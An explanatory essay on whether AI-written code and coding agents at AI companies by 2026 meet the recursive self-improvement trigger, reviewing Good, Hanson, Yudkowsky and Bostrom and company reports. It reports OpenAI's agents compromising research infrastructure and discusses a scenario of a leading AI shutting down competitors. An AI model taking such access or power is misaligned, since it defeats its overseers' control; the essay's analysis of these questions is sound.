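# Whether AI-Assisted AI Research Since 2024 Counts as the Recursive Self-Improvement Trigger

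## The forecasts, the trigger and the question

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, including their ability to make further improvements. Some forecasts connect this process with the competition between AI projects. In their simplest form, they predict that if AI begins to improve itself, one project will gain a decisive lead, an advantage so large that the other projects can no longer catch up or resist it. A project whose AI does the research gets its next AI sooner, and the next AI does the research better. A head start of a few months, which would matter little between two teams of human researchers, would then grow with every round because the leading project would also be speeding up fastest.

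Two facts from 2026 make this forecast hard to judge. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into its codebase as of May. Yet the companies remain close in capability. The nonprofit Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In November, the top two models on the index came from rival companies, Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI, as Hong (2026) noted in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

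The implications for the forecast depend on whether the current use of AI in AI research is the event the forecasters meant. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, brought researchers, officials and forecasters together in July 2025 to discuss this question. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), describes some observers who see the early stages of a self-improvement loop and others who see ordinary tools, a change comparable to replacing paper with spreadsheets.

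### The "if" part of the forecast

In the conditional sentence "If AI begins to improve itself, then one project will gain a decisive lead", the "if" part is the antecedent and the "then" part is the consequent. The trigger is the event the antecedent describes, which is the start of recursive self-improvement.

Suppose an engineer warns that if a certain dam breaks, the village below it will flood. While the dam stands, a dry village neither refutes nor supports the warning. The warning is tested only if the dam breaks, so a bet on it would be called off, and the stakes returned, in any year in which the dam held.

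The forecast about AI likewise fails in only one case, when the trigger has occurred, the time the forecast allows has run out, and no project has a decisive lead. The closeness of Anthropic and OpenAI is relevant only to the third condition.

Most forecasters also give probabilities, so even a failed forecast would count against them only to some degree. Suppose one forecaster gives a decisive lead a 90% chance once the trigger occurs, and another gives it 30%. If the trigger occurs and no lead follows, the odds shift by a factor of seven in favour of the second, because the first gave that outcome a 10% chance and the second gave it 70%. If the trigger has not occurred, and both expected rivals to stay close until then, the rivals' closeness does not shift the odds.

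AI research changes gradually, so no single, obvious event marks the trigger. This makes it easy to argue badly on either side. A defender of the forecast can argue that the trigger cannot have occurred because no project has a decisive lead. That follows if the forecast is true, but it can't help test the forecast, because inferring the trigger from its predicted effect makes the forecast impossible to refute. A critic can choose the loosest definition of self-improvement, declare it met, and count the closeness of rivals against a claim that no forecaster made. To avoid both mistakes, the description of the trigger must match what the forecasters specified and be something that someone could check without looking at how the companies rank.

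### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Anthropic divides the work of building one into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work more finely, into six phases and more than sixty tasks. It is patterned on O\*NET, a database economists use to look up the tasks that make up about 1,000 American jobs. The table below follows one invented idea, a new mix of training data that might improve a model's mathematics, through the six phases.

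| Phase | What belongs to it | The data-mix idea |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | A team lead gives the idea two weeks and a share of the chips |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | A researcher picks the mixes to compare, the size of the test models and the score that would count as success |
| Build | Code and datasets | Engineers filter the texts and write the training code |
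| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Several small models train on different mixes while someone watches for crashes |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | The researcher checks whether the gain is real and likely to hold in a larger model |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | A write-up goes to the people planning the next large model |

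Many such cycles precede one large training run, in which a great many chips work together to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers. A mistake in the large run costs far more than one in a small experiment, so researchers use small experiments to decide which changes to include in the large run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much of AI research as labour with the single goal of getting a new improvement into a core model. Researchers must design the improvement, write tests that measure it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and fit the successful ideas into the core run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole loop.

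Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. Earlier chatbots produced short snippets, which engineers copied into their own files. A coding agent edits the files directly, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. Anthropic reports that when a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of its training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it had isolated an obscure debugging flag as the cause, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the same work would normally take two to three days.

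The example belongs to the "run" phase. In the "decide" phase, people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic likewise finds that Claude is far behind skilled humans at choosing goals, even where it matches or beats them at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

All of this runs on compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Experiments and the large training run use it, and so do the agents, which are themselves large models. An agent might write the code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but the experiments would still have to wait for hardware. OpenAI calls compute a gating factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. Anthropic goes further, saying that if AI did the research alone, the supply of compute and the discovery of more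 efficient methods would entirely determine the pace. A project with the best research AI but too few chips might therefore fail to pull ahead, which makes the forecast's "then" less certain to follow from its "if".

### Automation, speed and distance

AI research automation means any use of AI to do part of the work of building better AI, from writing code to choosing research directions. Toner and colleagues use a similarly broad definition that includes full automation, where AI systems drive the entire process. Epoch AI rates the automation of each AI research task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works end to end with little or no human involvement. At 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the task under close direction. At 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves. Anthropic has applied this scale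 to itself, and in September it reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work and was not fully autonomous in any part the company had measured, according to Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

AI research automation clearly exists. Whether it counts as recursive self-improvement is harder to say, because authors disagree about how much human involvement the term allows. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and writes, "We are not there yet." *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026), published by the news site Axios, defines it as AI building better versions of itself without human guidance, and also concludes that AI isn't there yet. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) uses the term more loosely and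 says the process "may already be underway" with humans still in the loop.

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 2, a year's worth of progress takes six months. The multiplier can't be worked out from the share of code that AI writes alone. If writing code took up half the time that an improvement needs, agents that wrote it instantly would at most double the pace, because the other half would take as long as before. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after a rule about computer performance. Anthropic ran into it when agents produced more code and human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

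The distance between rivals can also be measured in two ways. One is lag, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Observers tend to estimate it from how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) is about as capable in cybersecurity as the top closed models were six to seven months earlier. That figure equals the lag only if the follower now advances from that level as fast as the leaders did.

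The capability gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's scores on a scale of ability at one moment. When GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, the gap was two points. The gap also depends on the scale, since Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software engineering alone (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

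When the pace of progress changes, the gap between two companies in points can change even if the lag in months does not. The gap roughly equals the lag times the speed at which the field advances. If a follower is six months behind in a field that gains 10 points a year, the gap is 5 points. If automation tripled the pace and the follower stayed six months behind, the gap would be 15 points. Both measures cover only public models, and Toner and colleagues report that researchers often work with new models before their release. The distance between what two companies have in house may therefore be larger or smaller than the distance between their products.

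### Three possible answers

If the trigger has not occurred, for instance because people still choose the goals, then the forecasts remain untested, and the closeness of the leading companies is evidence neither for nor against them. Forecasters who take this position should specify what level of automation would count as the trigger. Otherwise, they could say at every later stage that it had not yet occurred.

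If the trigger has been met, the forecasts can be scored, and the absence of a decisive lead counts against them. It counts heavily against a forecast that one project would break away within months, but less against one that allowed several years and could still prove correct. Forecasters could also argue that a company may hold a large advantage in a model it has not released.

The remaining answer is that the trigger is partly met, since AI could speed up its own development well before it takes over all of the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected that the argument in one of Anthropic's risk reports overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation (METR, 2026). Epoch AI also notes that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, could on some definitions start well before AI research is fully automated.

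How to score a partly met trigger depends on how the effect grows with automation. On the graded reading, partial automation should already produce a smaller version of the forecast effect, so the leader's advantage should be widening by now, perhaps only slightly. A steady or shrinking advantage counts against the forecasts, though less than it would after full automation. On the threshold reading, the effect appears only above some level of automation. Below that level, the forecasts predict nothing unusual, so a partly met trigger is scored as not met.

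New data may not settle which of these readings is right. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants who expected fast progress and those who expected a plateau each held assumptions that let them explain away contrary evidence. Those who expect a plateau see a task that AI cannot yet do as a lasting limit, while those who expect fast progress see it as the next source of rapid growth. If no bottleneck has appeared, there may be none, or it may not yet have begun to slow progress.

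## What the original forecasts said had to happen first

The statistician I. J. Good gave the forecast its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

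The trigger here is a very high level of ability. An AI that outdid every engineer at building AI but wrote history poorly would not meet the definition. Good also said that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine and that "later machines will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines."

Good separately described the period before the trigger, when the best intellectual work would perhaps come from people and machines in a very close, "symbiotic" relationship. Good's example was a chess player working with a computer. The computer is faster and more accurate at routine calculation, and the player has more imagination. Good added that much of the imagination in chess can become routine, so the machine might seem imaginative even to its own programmer. Good expected such partnerships to achieve enough by about 1980 to attract large grants, but did not count them as the explosion.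 By this standard, a company whose researchers direct coding agents is still in the period before the trigger, however much the agents contribute.

Good also forecast that the trigger would more probably than not occur within the twentieth century, and it did not. This failure does not refute his conditional forecast, which only says what would follow the trigger. If the trigger did occur, the fact that today's AI companies are closely matched would not count against the conditional forecast either, because Good compared machines with people and made no claim about one project's advantage over another.

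### A machine that rewrites its own thinking

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, exchanged blog posts centred on the claim about a single project. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", meaning one that would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and would happen in one AI or one project rather than across the whole economy.

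For Yudkowsky, recursive self-improvement required a particular kind of feedback, in which an AI's work improves its own ability to think. An AI that writes a chess program is no better at thinking afterwards. But if someone asks it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and it relies on such an algorithm itself, it can install the better version in its own code and use it for the next task.

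Yudkowsky argued that human history contains nothing like this. People invented farming, science and professional specialisation, and each invention made further inventions easier, but human brains stayed much the same. "Inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry," Yudkowsky wrote, adding, "Recursion that can rewrite the cognitive level is worth distinguishing." The cognitive level is the set of procedures that do the thinking, not the knowledge they produce.

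Yudkowsky argued that an AI project would gain nothing from recursion until the AI could make "improvements large enough to cascade into other improvements". Access to its own code would not be enough. He compared a newly built AI to a baby and said it would stop improving itself almost at once if its programmers left it alone. During that period, they would have to push it along with their own knowledge.

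### Why Eurisko and Engelbart's tools did not qualify

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some of these heuristics suggested new ones and could operate on any heuristic in the program, including themselves. For example, Eurisko started from the rule "investigate extreme cases" and arrived at "investigate cases close to extremes". People applied it to circuit design and to the war game Traveller, where it became champion without having played a human before.

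Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, and called it more recursive than either humans or natural selection. It could change its own rules, including its rules for changing rules, so if self-modification were the trigger, Eurisko would have met it some forty years ago. But each improvement led to too few new ones to cause an explosion. Lenat pruned the heuristics by hand, and eventually could not push the program any further. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people find a good design without trying a vast number of bad ones. Lenat had his own explanation, which led him to spend the following decades on Cyc, a huge hand-built store of common-sense knowledge.

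Hanson brought the other example into the debate, an imagined company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and repeat the process until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for human thought. His team built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system, and in 1968 demonstrated them, along with video conferencing and email, to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Few people have had as long a head start on so important a technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed.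 As Hanson and Yudkowsky record, Hanson saw no sign that the tools had made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. He argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. The failure of such a well-placed team to pull ahead gives reason to doubt that a small team of AIs would.

One of Yudkowsky's two answers was that Engelbart's tools helped only with the visible part of intellectual work. A word processor makes it easier to move paragraphs around, but not to think of the arguments. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. Only the part of that gain used to make better tools could contribute to the next round of improvement. Yudkowsky contrasted the real mouse with an imaginary one that raised its user's IQ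 by a point with every click, which might have started recursive self-improvement.

The other answer was that Engelbart's laboratory depended on hardware and software that many engineers elsewhere were developing. If a team creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% boost to its own productivity speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky argued that to pull ahead of the rest of the world, a project has to bring as much as possible of the work that drives its progress inside its self-improvement loop. A company that cannot do this may as well sell its tools, which gives everyone the same boost.

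This second argument matters for the forecast about rivals because it makes a decisive lead depend on how much of the relevant work a project's own AI can do. An AI might excel at everything it does and still leave its owner dependent on outside chipmakers, published research and human judgement. The owner's lead would then grow slowly, if at all.

### Hanson's objection to the word

Hanson denied that the feedback Yudkowsky described was new in kind. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, often in loops where one tool helps to improve a second, which then helps to improve the first. Such loops contribute to ordinary economic growth. Occasionally a set of tools meets especially favourable conditions and improves very quickly, but these "storms" usually run out. Hanson counted at most three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world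 economy substantially.

Hanson also pointed out that many important innovations let people deliberately improve something they previously had to accept as it was. Each thing people learn to improve makes the others easier to improve. The word "recursive" could apply to all of these changes, so he asked, "Why reserve that name only for changes to our mental architecture?"

Yudkowsky replied that a description can be too coarse to capture what is in dispute. "Innovations that help further innovation" covers both the plough and an AI editing its own source code, but past growth from ploughs is a poor guide to the AI if the AI's feedback loop works differently. People have to distinguish farming from self-rewriting AI before they can argue about whether the two will behave alike.

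Hanson makes a good case for using the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly. Engelbart's team did use its tools to make better tools, as does any toolmaker who uses tools. But if every such loop counts, the trigger occurred thousands of years ago, and critics can't score Yudkowsky's forecast, because no one was forecasting what would happen after that. Hanson is better understood as denying that the trigger would mark a sharp break with earlier growth. He expected the gains from better AI to spread as the gains from other innovations had.

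### The bond and the chip engineers

*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) tries to say more exactly what the loop needed. The post begins with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. Persuaded to invest, the friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and announces that earnings are now increasing earnings. But the friend's income rises only once, to $100,500, and stays there. The post replies, "You need a sustained recursion, not a one-off event." For compound growth, the friend must keep reinvesting the payments in more bonds. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, has the same limit when someone runs it on its own code. It speeds itself up once, but running it again brings no further improvement.

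The friend next suggests investing 0.1% of all earnings, including the earnings from bonds. Yudkowsky accepts this as a real feedback loop, but an extremely weak one that would take a long time to show and that any stronger loop would easily outpace. So even Yudkowsky, who wanted to define recursion narrowly, treats it as a matter of degree.

Yudkowsky proposed measuring the strength of a feedback loop by adding a one-time input and observing the effect. For example, if a person unexpectedly receives $10,000, the test is whether their earning power rises afterwards. It will rise clearly if they reinvest half of any windfall, but hardly at all if they just buy one $100 bond a year.

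The post then applies this test to the chipmaker Intel. One of Yudkowsky's regular critics had argued that chip engineers use computers to design better computers, so progress in chips was already recursive. Yudkowsky answered by imagining that Intel's engineers had to work on computers from 1998, ten years out of date, or that they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the speed but not copy the design. The usual estimate at the time was that computing power doubled every eighteen months. Yudkowsky guessed that the old machines would lengthen this to about nineteen months and the new ones would shorten it to about seventeen, because computing power was not what held the engineers back.

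A commenter disputed the guess, arguing that modern chips had become too complex for engineers to design or check without simulations on modern computers. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and pay somewhat more. Neither worked at Intel or had data, but someone with access to the company could have found out who was right.

For contrast, Yudkowsky imagined that Intel's engineers were software running on the chips they designed. Chips six doublings ahead would make them think 64 times faster and speed up progress by the same factor. *Sustained Strong Recursion* concludes that "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers."

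Coding agents fall between these two cases. They run on the chips and do some, but not all, of the engineers' work. The push test suits them well. A company could take away every model less than a year old from some of its researchers, or give them early access to a much better one, and measure how much the pace of their research changed. The result would not depend on how the company ranked against its rivals, so the test would not be circular.

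The test still lacks a threshold, as Hanson noticed. In the comments, which he and Yudkowsky reprint, he offered two possible definitions of "recursive". If it means accelerating growth, nobody yet knows which systems qualify. If it means a loop in which each factor helps the next, it includes many systems whose growth does not accelerate. Yudkowsky accepted neither definition and said that recursion was a way in which one version of a system differs from another. He said the question about Intel was whether a large change in its computers would change its progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson replied that he did not know what divided "tremendous" from "fractional", and the exchange ended without Yudkowsky giving a figure. Much of the present disagreement about whether the trigger has occurred stems from the lack of that figure.

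### A lower bar for ability

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restated the problem in terms of the return on "cognitive reinvestment," which is how much better at thinking an AI becomes when it uses its thinking to improve AI. An intelligence explosion requires returns high enough that each round of improvement makes a larger one possible.

On this view, Good's requirement was too strong, because an ultraintelligent machine would be "sufficient, but far more than necessary". The machine needs to be skilled at building AI, and it might have that skill while being poor at other things, such as persuading people to do what it wants. Yudkowsky also described an AI that builds a significantly better AI, which then uses its greater intelligence to build successors, so self-improvement need not mean an AI editing itself. Building successors is closer to how AI companies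 work, since they train a new model and retire the old one.

To estimate how much skill an AI would need to start an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky looked at two processes that had not started one. Natural selection has no foresight or understanding, yet it produced humans after trying, by a simple estimate, between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human computer scientists understand a great deal but can try very few designs by comparison, and sixty years of their work had not been enough. So an AI could be worse at computer science than they are and still start an explosion, if it made far more attempts, searched more efficiently than evolution, and used each improvement in its next search.

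At the top of the range, Yudkowsky placed an AI with the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, running very fast and in many copies. If that AI could not build something better than itself, people could not either, and there would be no intelligence explosion. The median guess was something much more capable than an improved compiler but significantly less capable than the fast von Neumann.

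Yudkowsky took seriously one argument for a higher bar, which is that mice would have a hard time doing better than chance at redesigning mice. If AI is similar, it can contribute little to its own development until it can do computer science about as well as people, and human researchers will have to develop it to that point. The trigger would then come late, after years of useful AI assistance.

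These passages make two common arguments look weak. Yudkowsky's version of the trigger never required AI to surpass people at everything, so people's remaining advantage at many things does not show that the trigger lies in the future. A long list of research tasks that AI performs well does not show that the trigger has occurred either, because the list does not measure the returns.

### One project or many

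An intelligence explosion could in principle happen to many projects at once. Yudkowsky considered this possibility by comparing countries. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, even though the country with the most knowledge should pull further and further ahead if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. China grew faster because it could easily import knowledge that already existed elsewhere. The ancestors of humans, by contrast, did leave the chimpanzees behind, because a useful mutation in one line could not cross into the other.

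AI projects might resemble either case, and the paper sketches an extreme version of each. In the local version, a few leading projects keep their research secret, and their systems differ so much that an improvement to one is of little use to another. One project then finds a basic improvement that the others lack, and its AI's progress becomes self-sustaining. A lead of seven days could grow large enough for the leading AI to shut down its competitors. In the global version, many projects have similar systems and trade or copy improvements. Each gets most of its progress from outside, and a project that falls behind can catch up easily.

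Yudkowsky leaned towards the local version, mainly because he expected very high returns. Leaks across the industry would matter a great deal if returns were lower, but hardly at all if a discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, because no rival would make the same discovery in that time. He came to see the global version as "not completely unthinkable" because Hanson had argued that successful AI designs would become more alike, and because open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing their methods.

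During the 2008 debate, Hanson listed factors that decide whether a leader breaks away from its competitors. He proposed that competitors end up further apart when they begin with unequal resources, when early wins help to secure later ones, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They end up closer together when information leaks, when they share standards, and when they need supplies from one another. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than some earlier breakthroughs mainly because information leaked more. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added several more, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Hanson did not see why AIs should have more of this advantage than human teams with good tools.

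How the forecast is scored depends heavily on whether confinement to one project belongs to the "if" or to the "then". If it belongs to the "then", the forecaster has predicted that leaks will be too slow to matter, and close rivals after the trigger count against that prediction. If it belongs to the "if", leaks mean that the condition was not met and the forecast was not tested. A forecaster may choose either, but must choose beforehand and judge confinement by looking at publications, departing staff and copied methods. Inferring leaks from rivals having stayed close would be circular again. Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast of a "local" increase puts confinement in the "then".

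### The crossover, and a forecast without a trigger

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the "crossover" as the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from people's work on it. The crossover requires less autonomy than Good's picture, in which machines design all later machines, because people may still contribute after it. It does not guarantee an explosion, because a system could do most of the work on itself and still improve slowly if each improvement was much harder to find than the last.

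The crossover depends on AI's share of the improvement, but companies tend to report other measures. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of merged code describes one input. If people came up with the ideas behind a new model, and the code that tested them was the easy part, AI could write nearly all of the code and remain well short of the crossover. Conversely, a single AI-written change to a training method might account for more of a model's progress than a million lines of routine software.

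When people and AI work together, the share is hard to calculate even with perfect records. Suppose a researcher chooses an experiment, an agent carries it out, and the result makes the next model 5% better. The agent had nothing to run until the researcher chose the experiment, and the researcher might never have had time to run it alone, so either could be credited with the whole 5%. It is more practical to ask how much slower the improvement would have been without AI, which leads back to the push test. Some later forecasts, including the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, avoid this problem by naming stages of automation instead.

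Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the trigger less central in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022). He treated self-improvement as one way AI could become far more capable than people, and did not make the danger depend on it. Someone who holds this view can expect a decisive lead with or without the trigger, so evidence that the trigger has not occurred is little reassurance to them, and checking the conditional forecast tests less of what they believe.

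Some of the conditions in these texts can be met without the others. Eurisko rewrote its own rules but had poor returns, Engelbart's team had a loop that contained too little of the work, and Yudkowsky's global explosion has high returns but no single winner. None of these texts defines the trigger as a share of code written by AI. The table below omits Hanson because he set no trigger.

| Author | Ability level | Autonomy | Share of improvement done by AI | Self-sustaining returns | Confinement to one project |
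|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Far above the cleverest person at every intellectual activity | Yes: machines design all later machines | All, once the first machine exists | Follow from the ability level | No claim |
| Yudkowsky in the 2008 debate | Enough insight for one improvement to lead to others | Yes: the AI rewrites its own thinking procedures | As much as possible of the work that drives progress; no figure | Required | Part of the prediction |
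| Yudkowsky in 2013 | Between an improved compiler and a fast, parallel von Neumann | Yes: the AI puts its own improvements to use | No figure | Required | A separate question; likely if returns are very high |
| Bostrom | The crossover sets no level | Partial: people may still contribute | More than half | A separate question | A separate question |
| Soares | Self-improvement is not a necessary step | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

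## What AI systems do in the labs' research

How close the leading companies are to any version of the trigger depends on which parts of their research AI now does. In 2024 it did few of them. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, which Epoch AI published that year, gave two examples of AI contributing directly to better AI. Models helped supervise the training of other models, and they wrote training material, known as synthetic data. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code.

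Almost everything outsiders know about the change since then comes from the companies themselves, through what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases". Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving AI*, covered a report in October that offered a rare look at how the companies are working towards self-improving AI. METR had more access than most outsiders when it wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Companies can publish only their successes, so how each figure was measured matters as much as the figure itself.

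### Where the agents' effort goes

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

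That ratio measures how long OpenAI's agents ran, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. An agent that spends five hours on a hopeless approach therefore raises the ratio more than one that finds a serious bug in ten minutes. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the figure means 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight-hour human day, added up across many agents working at once, including subagents that other agents start.

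OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate). In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company uses this term for a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. From January to July, OpenAI's agents succeeded more often at tasks of most lengths, according to an AI classifier that the company used to judge their sessions. But someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that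 would take a person four to eight hours.

### Build

Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is the share of lines of code merged into production that the company can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is conservative because Anthropic's attribution system misses some of Claude's work. People didn't write all of the remaining lines by hand either, since some came from other software.

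The amount of code has grown along with Claude's share of it. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason, which the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research gave in an October 2025 post, is that AI lets people easily produce a lot of code of very low value.

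Some of the extra code is valuable but has little to do with the next model. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, and without Claude it probably would not have been done. The fixes helped customers, but they did not move Anthropic's research four years ahead.

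Anthropic's staff do not all agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer is unsure what a solution would look like, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged each session and counted it as a success only if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. The mix of tasks also varies from month to month, which can change the rate even if Claude's ability stays the same.

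Claude now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws before the change is merged. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, which engineers had missed. Human review is already a bottleneck, but it remains necessary because the reviewer would have missed the rest.

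### Making training code faster

Success at speeding up code is unusually easy to measure. Anthropic tests each Claude model it releases by giving it the code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

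Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and people have already optimised a company's production code many times. The comparison between models is more reliable because each started from the same point. The human comparison is good evidence that Claude does better than an expert can in a day, but a researcher with a month might get well above 4.

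Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, gives a better idea of how much such optimisation helps in practice. An engineer supplies a working program and an automatic test that scores it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, the test scores each new version, and the system bases the next round of proposals on the best ones. Google used AlphaEvolve to improve a kernel, a small routine that chips run repeatedly, used in training Gemini itself. The kernel became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

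Gemini had therefore helped make its own training cheaper more than a year before the reports from Anthropic and OpenAI. This was a real feedback loop, but the saving was small, and people had chosen the problem and how to score solutions to it.

### Run

Epoch AI divides the "run" phase into watching training and evaluation runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and serving models to users. Much of this is troubleshooting, and OpenAI's staff say the agents excel at it. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts also became less frequent in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have moved.

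OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased as well, but the company's supply of compute also grew significantly, which may explain some of the increase in experiments.

Rerunning other people's experiments was one of the earlier research tasks that AI learned to do. CORE-Bench, a public benchmark, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. However, a published paper with its code and data attached is simpler to work with than a half-finished experiment on a company's cluster.

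Agents that look after a cluster need access to it, and the risks of that access can slow research. An agent may be able to run an experiment before a company can safely let it do so. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. The compute going into reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams changed how they worked.

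### Design

In April 2026, Anthropic published a test in which Claude both designed and ran experiments on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This question matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are.

The test measures how much of the gap between two scores a method recovers. The lower score is the weak supervisor's, and the higher score is the strong model's when it trains on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, recovered 97%.

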